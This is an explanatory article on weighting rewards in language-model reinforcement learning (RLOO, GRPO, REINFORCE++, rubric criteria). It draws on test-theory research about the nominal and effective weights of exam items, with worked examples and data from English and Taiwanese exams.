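# Importance-weighted rewards for language models, judged by research on weighting test items

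## What item weights and weighted rewards are

An item weight is a number that sets how much one part of a test counts toward the total. A question marked "10 points" on an exam has five times the weight of one marked "2 points". Some researchers now weight rewards in the same way to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each. A designer can make the reward larger for the questions, or the features of an answer, that matter more.

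*Every Question Has Its Own Value* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a model larger rewards for correct answers to questions worth more marks, because maximising the number of correct answers does not necessarily maximise the exam total. But a larger reward is only an input to training. We still have to measure whether it raises the model's success on a 10-point question more than equal rewards would have, if need be at the expense of a 2-point question. Test researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1920s, which is whether giving an exam question more points makes it matter more to the result. Some of their mathematics applies to rewards, but only once it is clear which parts of a test correspond to which parts of training.

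### A small exam

Suppose five students sit an exam of three questions, with no partial credit.

| Student | Question A (2 points) | Question B (3 points) | Question C (10 points) | Number right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | right | right | right | 3 | 15 |
| Ben | right | right | wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Carla | right | wrong | right | 2 | 12 |
| Dev | right | wrong | wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Eva | wrong | right | wrong | 1 | 3 |
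| Pass rate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |

Each question is an item, which the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines as any question, exercise or task that requires a response from the test taker. The points column is a composite, a total formed by adding several weighted scores. The examiner multiplies each item's score, 1 or 0, by its nominal weight of 2, 3 or 10. The "number right" column is also a composite, with unit weights, meaning every item has a weight of one. Ben and Carla tie under unit weights, but Carla leads by seven points under the nominal weights. An item's effective weight, its actual influence on the total, may differ from its nominal weight.

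The pass rate, p, is the proportion of examinees who get an item right. It depends on both the item and the group, so a stronger class would have produced a higher p on question C.

Carla's 12 points include some luck. She may have guessed question C, or slipped on question B through haste. Classical test theory, a standard statistical model of test scores, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E, where the true score is the average Carla would earn over an unlimited number of equivalent exams. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error:

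$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

Validity is a separate property. It concerns how closely a score tracks what the examiner wants to measure or predict. If this exam selects trainee pharmacists, its validity depends on whether high scorers go on to dispense drugs more accurately, and an exam could put the five students in the same order every time while predicting nothing of the kind. (NCME defines validity more broadly, as the support that evidence and theory give to a particular interpretation of scores, but the narrower sense is enough for a discussion of weights.)

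Weights can change both properties. *Estimating the reliability of composite scores* (2013), a summary from the English exams regulator Ofqual, describes a qualification with two units whose reliabilities are 0.83 and 0.91. The reliability of the composite ranges from 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the unit weights and the statistical model used to estimate it. The summary also lists several reasons for giving a component extra weight: it may be more reliable, more valid, better at separating strong candidates from weak ones, or harder. None of these is quite the same as being more important, and a reader can't tell from a nominal weight of 10 which reason led to it.

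### Training on a right-or-wrong reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. This makes the model a policy, and training changes the policy by making some answers more probable and others less. In the simplest case, the reward comes from an automatic checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The checker can, for instance, compare a final number with the answer key or run tests on code.

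Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, illustrate the training loop with a model that attempts one maths problem eight times. Each attempt is called a rollout. A checker scores all eight, and the training rule subtracts a baseline, usually some average of the scores, from each score to get the rollout's advantage. The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. A group is informative when it contains both right and wrong attempts, because it then has successes to reinforce and failures to move away from.

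The rule underneath is an old one called REINFORCE. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for reviving it in language-model training, with the whole answer treated as a single action. For a question x, an answer y with reward r(y), a baseline b and a policy π with parameters θ, the average update is

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

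The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more probable. The factor in front of it determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

Subtracting the baseline b from the reward makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero, and the term that a constant b multiplies therefore averages to zero. This argument requires b to be independent of the rollout it applies to, which is why the first of the three methods below leaves each rollout out of its own baseline.

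That method is RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. With k rollouts to the same question and rewards r₁ to r_k, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the mean reward of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{m \neq i} r_m$$

The estimate stays exactly unbiased because the rollout's own reward isn't used to compute its baseline, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

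GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), whose training runs drew 64 answers per question. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

Here the rollout contributes to its own baseline, but this does little harm. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly (k − 1)/k times the RLOO advantage, and the learning rate can absorb that constant. The main difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.

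REINFORCE++ normalises over the whole batch, meaning all the rollouts to all the questions in one training step. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, give two versions. The plain one subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation (a penalty for drifting from the original model, which the method folds into the reward, is left out here):

$$A_i^{\text{R++}} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\text{batch})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{batch})}$$

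The second version subtracts the group mean first and only then normalises the results over the batch.

The differences are visible in a batch of two questions with eight rollouts each, where the model gets the hard question right twice and the easy one all eight times.

| Method | Hard question: right answer | Hard question: wrong answer | Easy question: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 | 0 |
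| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| REINFORCE++, plain | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| REINFORCE++, group mean first | +2.45 | −0.82 | 0 |

Only plain REINFORCE++ gives the easy question any advantage. Its baseline is the batch mean of 0.625, and every right answer in the batch scores above that, including all eight answers to the easy question.

Hu and colleagues prefer to use the standard deviation of the whole batch because a group of four or eight rollouts gives a noisy estimate, and because dividing by a value close to zero can make an advantage very large. The second problem is limited when rewards are right-or-wrong. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is at least about 0.33, so no GRPO advantage can exceed about 2.65. Graded scores can differ by arbitrarily little, so their standard deviation has no such minimum.

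### Two places to put a weight

A question weight multiplies the whole reward for one question. If v is the weight and cᵢ is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

$$r_i = v\,c_i$$

Every rollout to that question has the same v. Yu and colleagues' exam marks work this way, after some rescaling.

Many tasks have no single right answer to check. A question about a patient's symptoms may call for a reply that names the likely cause, mentions a warning sign and avoids a dangerous recommendation. A designer can write those requirements down as a rubric and have a second language model judge each one separately, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did for medicine and science. A criterion weight is the number attached to one requirement. With weight wⱼ on criterion j, and cᵢⱼ equal to 1 if rollout i satisfies it, the reward is

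$$r_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A right-or-wrong check is a rubric with one criterion. A designer can use both kinds of weight at once by multiplying this fraction by v.

The exam table also shows why the weight's position matters. Suppose the five students are five rollouts for one medical question, and questions A, B and C are three criteria with weights 2, 3 and 10. Under unit weights, Ben's rollout scores 2/3 against a group mean of 0.6, so its advantage is slightly positive and training makes answers like it more likely. Under the nominal weights, it scores 5/15 against a mean of 0.49, so its advantage is negative and training makes such answers less likely. Criterion weights can therefore change whether training encourages or discourages an individual answer. A positive question weight cannot change the order of the rollouts for its question, because a correct answer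 with a reward of 1 or 10 still ranks above an incorrect answer with a reward of 0.

### How closely training resembles a test

Criterion weights closely resemble test item weights. Rollouts correspond to examinees, and criteria to items. The same criteria apply to every rollout, and the weighted sum is a composite in the ordinary sense. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) relies on this correspondence. It fits a standard model from testing to rubric verdicts, giving each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones.

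The scores are also used in the same way. In GRPO with rubrics, as *SetGRPO* (2026) explains, all the responses in a group share one centre and one scale, so each response's advantage depends on the rewards of the entire group. Testers would call this a norm-referenced score, one that gets its meaning from comparison with a reference population, as in grading on a curve.

Some differences remain even here. The reference population is tiny, and with eight rollouts a criterion's observed pass rate can only change in steps of one eighth. Yazdani and colleagues' model also assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality, which is plausible for a set of scientific reasoning steps but less so for a rubric that mixes accuracy with tone. Finally, an exam only has to rank the candidates, whereas training uses the scores to update the model's parameters. The advantages set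 how much each response counts in that update, but its direction also depends on the responses' gradients.

Question weights fit the analogy more loosely. The questions resemble test items, but it is hard to tell what corresponds to the examinees. Each rollout answers only one question, so it has no total across questions by which to rank it. The nearest arrangement in testing is matrix sampling, in which different groups of test takers receive different short sets of items because nobody has time for all of them. RLOO and GRPO compare a rollout only with other rollouts for the same question. Plain REINFORCE++ compares rewards across questions by using a common baseline, but each rollout still has no total over several items. Only the policy as a whole has a composite across questions, which is the sum of each question's points times its pass rate, and that is the score of a single examinee.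 Ranking becomes possible when somebody compares two trained models, or two stages of one model, on the same set of questions.

One idea from test theory still applies despite the looser fit. An item that everybody passes or everybody fails cannot separate examinees, and *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) compares this to the common practice of discarding training tasks whose pass rate is zero or one. The parallel concerns comparisons among rollouts for the same question and does not make them comparable with rollouts for another question.

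The main limit of both kinds of weight is that test research treats a person's ability as fixed during the test, while training is meant to change the model being scored. Yazdani and colleagues draw this contrast with earlier uses of test theory, which measured a fixed person or model. Their method re-estimates the criteria from new verdicts at every step. The updated estimates correlated better than frozen ones with the next step's pass rates, by 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. The gain is small and comes from experiments with one training run per condition, so it is evidence that criteria drift as the policy changes, but not that they drift fast.

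Weighted rewards also create a feedback loop that an exam lacks. Cutting question C from 10 points to 2 after the exam changes Carla's total but not her knowledge. In training, changing a reward weight changes the update to the policy, and the updated policy then has different pass rates on the weighted items.

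## Nominal and effective weights in test scores

In the five-student exam, question B carries 3 of the 15 points, or 20%, but accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the students' totals. Question C carries 67% of the points and accounts for 92% of the variation. Such gaps are normal. Adams and Murphy (1982), in *The achieved weights of examination components*, observed that the parts of an exam rarely contribute equally to the final result. English exam researchers call a part's effective weight its achieved weight.

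### The variance of a weighted sum

An exam can rank people only if their totals differ, so the usual measure of a component's influence is its share of the variance of the totals. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Stanley and Wang's (1968) survey *Differential Weighting* starts from the variance of a weighted sum.

Let the composite be C = Σ wᵢXᵢ, where Xᵢ is the score on component i and wᵢ is its nominal weight. A student's distance from the mean total is the weighted sum of her distances from the component means. Squaring that sum and averaging over all students gives

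$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} w_i w_j \sigma_{ij}$$

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of components i and j. The covariance equals their correlation times their two standard deviations, so it is positive when students who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Each pair of components appears twice in the double sum, once as ij and once as ji. Assigning one of the two terms to each component gives the contribution of component i:

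$$k_i = w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + w_i\sum_{j \neq i} w_j\sigma_{ij} = \operatorname{Cov}(w_iX_i,\, C)$$

The contributions add up to the variance of the composite, so dividing each by Var(C) produces effective weights that sum to one.

Suppose a multiple-choice paper has a standard deviation of 15 points and an essay has one of 5. The correlation between them is 0.5, and both have a nominal weight of one. Their covariance is 0.5 × 15 × 5 = 37.5, and the contributions are

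$$k_{\text{choice}} = 15^2 + 37.5 = 262.5 \qquad k_{\text{essay}} = 5^2 + 37.5 = 62.5$$

The essay contributes 62.5 of the total variance of 325, or 19%, although the examiner meant it to count for half. Doubling its nominal weight would raise its share to 37%, and tripling it would raise the share to 50%. The maximum marks do not appear in the formula, so the examiner could not have worked this out from them.

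The same calculation for the five students shows how much the covariances can matter.

| Question | Share of points | From its own variance | From covariances | Contribution | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 points) | 13.3% | 0.64 | +1.12 | 1.76 | 6.6% |
| B (3 points) | 20.0% | 2.16 | −1.68 | 0.48 | 1.8% |
| C (10 points) | 66.7% | 24.00 | +0.40 | 24.40 | 91.6% |

Question B has more points than question A and a larger variance of its own, but it has a smaller effective weight. Eva got B right and everything else wrong, while Carla got B wrong and everything else right, so B's marks partly cancel the differences that the other two questions create. If B were worth one point instead of three, its contribution would be negative (−0.32), and its marks would on balance bring the totals closer together. Question C dominates largely because the formula squares its weight. C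 has five times the points of question A, so its own variance counts 25 times as heavily.

### What dividing by the standard deviation repairs

*Obtaining Intended Weights When Combining Students' Scores* (Oosterhof, 1987), a training module for teachers, gives an example in which the exam with more points has less effect on students' ranking. Angela, Melvin and Vicki take one exam out of 50 and another out of 100. They score 38, 42 and 46 on the first, and 90, 88 and 86 on the second. Their totals are 128, 130 and 132, which rank them in the same order as the first exam and the reverse order of the second. The first exam determines the ranking because its scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 4 compared with 2 for the second.

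Oosterhof recommends dividing each score by the standard deviation of its component before applying any weights. All three students then have a total of 54.5, as they should if two opposite rankings count equally. Oosterhof warns that multiplying by the desired weights without this step only changes the weights "from one unknown value to another".

Dividing each component's scores by their standard deviation gives the multiple-choice paper and the essay equal shares, as tripling the essay's weight does. Each component then has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the other, so each contributes 1.5 to the variance of the total. Two standardised components with equal nominal weights always contribute equally, because both have a variance of 1 and they share one correlation.

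With unequal weights, standardising the scores only approximately produces the intended weighting, even for two components. If the examiner wants the multiple-choice paper to count twice as much as the essay and gives the standardised scores weights of 2 and 1, their contributions to the variance of the total are 4 + 1 = 5 and 1 + 1 = 2. The multiple-choice paper therefore contributes 71% of the variance instead of the intended 67%.

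With three or more components, even equal weights can fail. The contribution of a standardised component with a nominal weight of one is

$$k_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}$$

so a component that correlates more strongly with the others gets a larger share. Suppose a reading test and a vocabulary test correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.2 with a drawing test. Reading and vocabulary each contribute 2.0 and drawing contributes 1.4, which makes the effective weights 37%, 37% and 26%. The first two tests largely measure the same thing, and that thing gets counted twice.

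How much this matters depends on how uneven the correlations are. *Choice of Weighting Scheme in Forming the Composite* (Chang, 2009) used the scores of 5,000 examinees on Taiwan's Basic Competence Test, which has five subjects with equal nominal weights.

| Subject | Standard deviation | Effective weight, scores simply added | Effective weight after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
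| Chinese | 14.4 | 18.8% | 20.1% |
| English | 19.5 | 25.4% | 19.5% |
| Mathematics | 16.3 | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| Natural science | 12.3 | 16.3% | 20.4% |
| Social studies | 13.9 | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Simply adding the scores gave English more than one and a half times the weight of natural science. Dividing each subject's scores by their standard deviation removed nearly all of this inequality, because every pair of subjects had a correlation between 0.79 and 0.88. The remaining inequality reflects the correlations, since English correlates least with the other subjects and has the smallest share, while natural science correlates most and has the largest. An examiner who wanted each subject to count for exactly 20% would have to calculate nominal weights that take the correlations into account.

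Chang also tried giving higher nominal weights to subjects with more reliable tests. English was the most reliable, so it received 32% of the nominal weight. Its scores were also already the most spread out, which raised its effective weight to 40%. The same reason for giving a component extra weight may therefore count twice, through both its nominal weight and the spread of its scores.

Standardising also has a drawback. Chang cites the test theorist Harold Gulliksen, who advised against routinely dividing by the standard deviation. A standard deviation reflects real differences between people, measurement error and the length of the test. A component may have a small one because the examinees hardly differ in what it measures, and dividing by it then enlarges whatever noise is left. Hu and colleagues raise a similar objection to dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a small group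 of rollouts.

### When the total is read against a fixed standard

All of this assumes that the total is used to compare examinees with one another. Stanley and Wang make an exception for absolute grading, where the examiner compares each total with a standard fixed in advance. In that case, the nominal weights are the effective ones.

Their example is a 35-point question that everyone fails. Every examinee scores zero on it, so its variance and covariances are zero. The variance formula therefore gives it an effective weight of zero, and it has no influence on the ranking. But if the exam has 100 points in all, nobody can score above 65, and a pass mark of 70 would fail the entire class.

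Oosterhof makes the same distinction for teachers. A component's weight depends only on its maximum points when grades are based on the percentage of points earned, and only on the spread of its scores when grades are based on rank. Oosterhof grades a class of 25 students both ways, with one exam meant to count double and the same number of each grade awarded. Four students get different grades under the two methods. A teacher therefore has to decide what the grades mean before choosing how to weight the scores.

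*A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components* questions the use of rank orders and variances to measure the weight of components in exams that do not grade candidates against each other. It proposes a measure based on the value of a mark, which is meant to work whether or not candidates are graded against each other.

Reinforcement learning uses both kinds of comparison. Under the group baselines of RLOO and GRPO, a 10-point rubric criterion that all eight rollouts satisfy raises every reward equally and cancels out of the advantages, just as the 35-point question drops out of the ranking. But a model's exam total is an absolute score, so learning to answer a 10-point question adds ten points whether or not other models can answer it. A designer who wants to raise that total therefore cares about nominal weights, even when training depends on differences within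 a group.

### The dispute over what counts as a contribution

The formula for kᵢ gives each component half of every covariance it shares, a convention researchers have long disagreed about. In *Regression Analysis of Linear Composite Variance*, Creager and Valentine (1962) reviewed the problem of defining a component's effective contribution. They proposed an alternative based on a series of regressions, but it works only when all the components correlate positively.

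Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, proves geometrically that a component's unique contribution to the variance of the composite can be defined unambiguously if and only if the components are uncorrelated. The proof uses Pappus's generalisation of Pythagoras's theorem.

Each component can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to their correlation. When the two arrows are laid end to end, the composite is the arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second. If they are at right angles, their squared lengths add by Pythagoras's theorem, so the multiple-choice paper would contribute 225 and the essay 25, for a total of 250. With a correlation of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the composite's squared length is 325. The extra 75 exists only because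 the two components vary together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

The essay's contribution now depends on the order in which the two parts are added. Adding it to the multiple-choice paper raises the variance from 225 to 325, an increase of 100, or 31% of the final total. If the essay comes first, it adds only its own variance of 25, or 8%. The average of 25 and 100 is 62.5, which is the essay's contribution under the formula. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) proves that a component's covariance with the total equals its Shapley value, a term from game theory for the average amount a participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

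The Shapley result is a good reason to split the covariances equally, since the alternative is to favor one order of adding components over another. It doesn't remove the ambiguity that Carlson identified, and the resulting shares can be hard to interpret. In Oosterhof's class of three, the two exams have variances of 16 and 4 and a covariance of −8, so their contributions are 8 and −4, or 200% and −100% of the total variance. Under Oosterhof's rule that weight is proportional to standard deviation, the first exam counts twice as much as the second. Both results are correct under their own definitions, but only the second is much help to a teacher.

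Effective weight also depends on which part of the score variance is measured. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, considers a hypothetical test in which 100 multiple-choice items supply 60% of the score range and four free-response items supply 40%. Generalizability theory separates lasting differences between people from several sources of error. The multiple-choice items account for 58% of the variance in what amounts to the true score, close to their nominal share, but for only 32% of the error variance. The free-response items therefore have an effective weight of 42% in true-score variance and 68% in error variance.

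In ordinary exams, where components correlate positively, the definitions of effective weight usually differ only in the size of the gap they give between nominal and effective weights. The essay's share is 8%, 19% or 31% under the calculations above, and 25% if weight is proportional to standard deviation, all well below the 50% that the examiner intended.

### Intended and achieved weights in English public exams

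Exam boards already publish intended weights, so it is possible to check them against real results. Stringer (2014), in *The Achieved Weightings of Assessment Objectives as a Source of Validity Evidence*, did this for most of the GCSEs and A-levels set by AQA, an English exam board. Students typically take GCSEs at 16 and A-levels at 18. The intended weight of a unit is its share of the available marks, and this is the weight an examiner chooses implicitly by adding marks together, as *Estimating the reliability of composite scores* points out. Stringer computes the achieved weight as

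$$\text{achieved weight} = \frac{r_{ct}\,s_c}{s_t}$$

where r_ct is the correlation between the unit and the total, s_c is the standard deviation of the unit and s_t that of the total. This is the covariance share again, since multiplying the top and bottom by s_t gives the covariance of the unit with the total over the variance of the total.

| Qualification | Candidates | Intended weights of units (%) | Achieved weights (%) |
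|---|---|---|---|
| A-level Physical Education | 7,725 | 30 / 20 / 30 / 20 | 34.0 / 9.3 / 37.2 / 19.4 |
| GCSE Additional Applied Science, main route | 12,820 | 20 / 40 / 40 | 27.0 / 25.6 / 47.4 |
| A-level Physics A, main coursework route | 3,462 | 20 / 20 / 10 / 20 / 20 / 10 | 15.3 / 16.8 / 5.7 / 25.7 / 27.7 / 8.8 |
| GCSE Business and Communication Systems | 15,207 | 40 / 35 / 25 | 40.6 / 33.8 / 25.6 |

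The largest relative shortfall in the table is in physical education, where the first practical unit had less than half its intended weight. Stringer's explanation is that people who choose the subject tend to be good at sport, so most of them do well on the practical unit. It therefore hardly separates them, and the written papers decide the ranking. In applied science, the written paper had less weight than intended and the two portfolio units had more.

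Physics shows a pattern that Stringer found across A-levels. The three first-year units are less demanding than the three second-year units. Each year was meant to count for half, but the achieved split was 38 to 62 because the easier units separated the candidates less well. Stringer doesn't think this is necessarily a fault, since one might want the harder material to count for more, but nobody had chosen the size of the shift.

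Many qualifications, including business and communication systems, came close to their intended weights. Across GCSEs, written papers fell short of their intended weights by 0.84 percentage points on average, while coursework and other units exceeded theirs by 0.91. Stringer considers these averages too small to have systematic practical consequences. But they average signed differences, so a unit 10 points too heavy cancels one 10 points too light. The averages rule out a large general bias against written papers, but we can infer little from them about any single exam.

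Stringer also analysed individual papers. In one media studies paper, taken by 7,184 candidates who chose the same essay, the essay carried 32 of the 80 marks, or 40%, but its achieved weight was 48.6%. In another, an essay intended to count for 60% had an achieved weight of 69.4%. In the first paper, the essay marks were about as spread out as the short-question marks, with a standard deviation of about 18% of the available marks for the essay and between 17% and 19% for each of the four short questions. The essay gained its extra weight through its correlation with the total, which was 0.84, compared with about 0.6 for the short questions. Some of that correlation arises because the essay is itself a large part of the total. Differences between candidates also partly average out across several short answers, unless the answers correlate perfectly, whereas a single 32-mark answer has no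 such averaging.

The gaps can be even wider for single questions. On a biology paper with 58,613 candidates, a two-mark question had an intended weight of 4.4% but an achieved weight of 1.1%, because almost everyone got full marks (the mean was 1.94).

An exam board could rescale the marks afterwards to restore the intended weights, but Stringer urges caution because candidates prepare for an exam, and divide their time during it, according to the marks on offer. If the board changes those marks later, candidates may be ranked differently than if they had known the new marks from the start. Reweighting may also change what schools teach, so that fixing one paper causes a problem in the next.

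Not every component needs to achieve its intended weight. Some exams reserve a few marks for spelling, punctuation and grammar, and these may barely correlate with the rest of the paper. Stringer suggests that their purpose may be to make candidates write carefully rather than to distinguish between them. The marks can serve this purpose with an effective weight close to zero, because candidates respond to the marks on offer, not to the variance in the resulting scores.

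## Why changing the weights in a long test barely changes the ranking

In the five-student exam, the weighted points correlate 0.90 with the number of right answers, even though question C carries five times as many points as question A. A longer exam would usually raise this correlation. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that when a test has many positively correlated items, almost any positive weights lead to the same predictions. Gulliksen published a more general version in 1950.

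In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) reduces Wilks's conditions to two. A higher score on each item must go with more of whatever the test is meant to predict, and the items must correlate positively with one another. Most exams meet both conditions without being designed to.

### How agreement grows with the number of items

Suppose a test has n standardised items and every pair of them has the same correlation r. Each item score then splits into a part F that all the items share and a part eᵢ that belongs to item i alone:

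$$X_i = \sqrt{r}\,F + \sqrt{1-r}\;e_i$$

In a pharmacy exam, F might be general knowledge of drugs, while eᵢ covers everything peculiar to one question, including lucky guesses. Multiplying each item by its weight and adding up gives

$$\sum_i w_i X_i = \sqrt{r}\,\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)F + \sqrt{1-r}\,\sum_i w_i e_i$$

The weights multiply every student's F by the same number, so they can't change how students rank on the shared part. They can affect the ranking only through the parts specific to single items. Those parts are unrelated to one another and partly cancel when added, so with equal weights the variance of their sum grows in proportion to n, while the variance of the shared part grows in proportion to n². In a long test, both the weighted and the unweighted total are therefore mostly F.

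The exact correlation depends on how unequal the weights are. Let c be their standard deviation divided by their mean. The covariance of the weighted and unweighted totals is Σwᵢ[(1 − r) + rn], the variance of the unweighted total is n[(1 − r) + rn], and that of the weighted total is (1 − r)Σwᵢ² + r(Σwᵢ)². Putting these together gives

$$\operatorname{corr} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-r)+rn}{(1+c^2)(1-r)+rn}}$$

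The spread of the weights, c, appears only next to (1 − r), which does not grow with the number of items, n. The term rn does grow and eventually becomes much larger than the rest, so in a long test the spread of the weights has little effect on the ranking.

| Correlation between items (r) | Spread of weights (c) | 5 items | 20 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
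| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The spread is 0.5 when half the items are worth one point and half are worth three, and 1 when nine items in ten are worth one point and the rest are worth six. If the items are uncorrelated, lengthening the test doesn't make differently weighted totals agree more, because the items have nothing in common for the totals to reflect.

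This result applies to ranking examinees who have answered the same items. If twenty trained models took a 500-question benchmark, points and plain accuracy would probably rank them in much the same order. But the result doesn't show that question weights have little effect on training, because a rollout has no total across questions. A rubric does give each rollout a total, but over fewer items. With ten criteria and r = 0.1, the correlation between weighted and unweighted totals is 0.95 when the spread of the weights is 0.5, and 0.82 when it is 1.

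### Real exams with new weights

Test researchers tried many times to improve exams by weighting the items. Wang and Stanley reviewed the results in 1970 and judged the practice either ineffective or "so slightly effective as to be impractical". Benton (2018), in *Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection*, quotes that verdict and checks it against 515 exams from the English exam group Cambridge Assessment. At least 5,000 candidates took each exam. The exams had 11 to 78 items, with a median of 30.

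Benton had reason to suspect that the existing marks might over-reward long answers. Long questions add less reliability per mark than short ones, and an average six-mark question seems to add about as much reliability as three one-mark questions.

To look for better weights, Benton measured each candidate's general ability by their results in all the other exams they took in the same session. Benton then ran a regression for each exam to find the item weights that best predicted this measure. The average multiplier was 1.29 for one-mark items and 0.59 for items worth 15 marks or more. When Benton rescored the exams with these average multipliers, the new totals correlated with the old ones at 0.985 or higher in every exam, with a median of 0.999. The median correlation with general ability rose from 0.777 to 0.778.

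The formula predicts nearly the same thing. Benton's multipliers have a spread of only about 0.16 across all the items. With 30 items and r set to 0.14, Benton's estimate of the reliability of a one-mark item, the formula gives 0.998. This is a rough check, since real items have unequal variances and correlations. It also covers only mild changes in weight. Making some questions worth ten times as much as others could produce a far wider spread.

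Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004), in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, made larger changes to the weights in a ninth-grade maths test in Ontario. The test had two forms, taken by 1,256 and 1,188 students. Each form had multiple-choice, short-answer and extended questions, with about two thirds of the marks for the extended questions. Three new schemes changed that share to 40%, 60% or 80%. The lowest of the six correlations with the unweighted totals was 0.974. The three types of question measured nearly the same thing, which helps explain why the correlations were so high even though the weights acted on just three components. An earlier analysis had put the correlations between the types at 0.8 to 0.9 after allowing for measurement error.

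Even when two sets of scores correlate highly, many students can end up at different performance levels. Childs and colleagues also compared the weighted totals with scores from item response theory, a family of statistical models that can give more weight to items that better separate stronger students from weaker ones. Under the 60% scheme, the two kinds of score correlated at 0.92 on one form and 0.94 on the other, but about a quarter of the students changed level on a five-level scale. Some of these changes had nothing to do with weights, because the item response scores ignored skipped questions while the totals counted them as zero.

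Highly correlated scores can also differ in validity, as the psychologist Robert McCornack warned in 1956. If one total has a validity of a, meaning here its correlation with some outcome, and a correlation of ρ with a second total, then the validity of the second total must lie in the range

$$a\rho \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-\rho^2)}$$

With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.98, the new validity could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.66. New weights could therefore leave a ranking almost intact and still make the exam a much better or worse predictor. But validity would reach either end of that range only if the small difference between the two totals correlated perfectly with whatever the first total failed to predict. In a long test, that difference consists mostly of what is specific to single items, which seldom has much to do with the outcome. For an exam with Benton's median values, a = 0.777 and ρ = 0.999, the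 formula would allow a validity from 0.75 to 0.80, but the median validity hardly changed. The only way to be sure is to measure validity directly, as Benton did.

### Equal weights against the best possible ones

Psychologists who have data on an outcome, such as students' later grades, can use multiple regression to find the weights that make a weighted total of several measures correlate as highly as possible with that outcome. Equal weights can't predict the outcome better than regression weights in the sample used for the regression, but they often do in a new sample.

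The best-known evidence comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes for three of Dawes's data sets. The researchers standardised all the measures and fixed the sign of each weight in advance. For random weights, the table gives the average correlation over 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, with any minus signs removed from the weights.

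| Outcome | Cases and measures | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, new cases | Regression weights, original cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 measures | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

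Equal weights beat regression weights on new cases in both groups of students. Regression fits its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample, so they do worse when those patterns don't recur. Equal weights avoid this error because they aren't estimated from the sample. Wainer adds that a few extreme cases can distort regression weights but not equal ones.

The advantage of equal weights shrinks as the sample grows. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per measure before its weights outperform equal ones on new data. The Illinois study had only nine students per measure. In the Oregon study, the weights came from half the sample, or about 18 students per measure, which is within that range. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per measure, and regression easily outperformed equal weights.

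At Illinois, random weights lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.51, so ten measures were not enough to make the weights irrelevant. The data support only the narrower claim that equal weights are a safe choice when nobody can estimate the right ones well.

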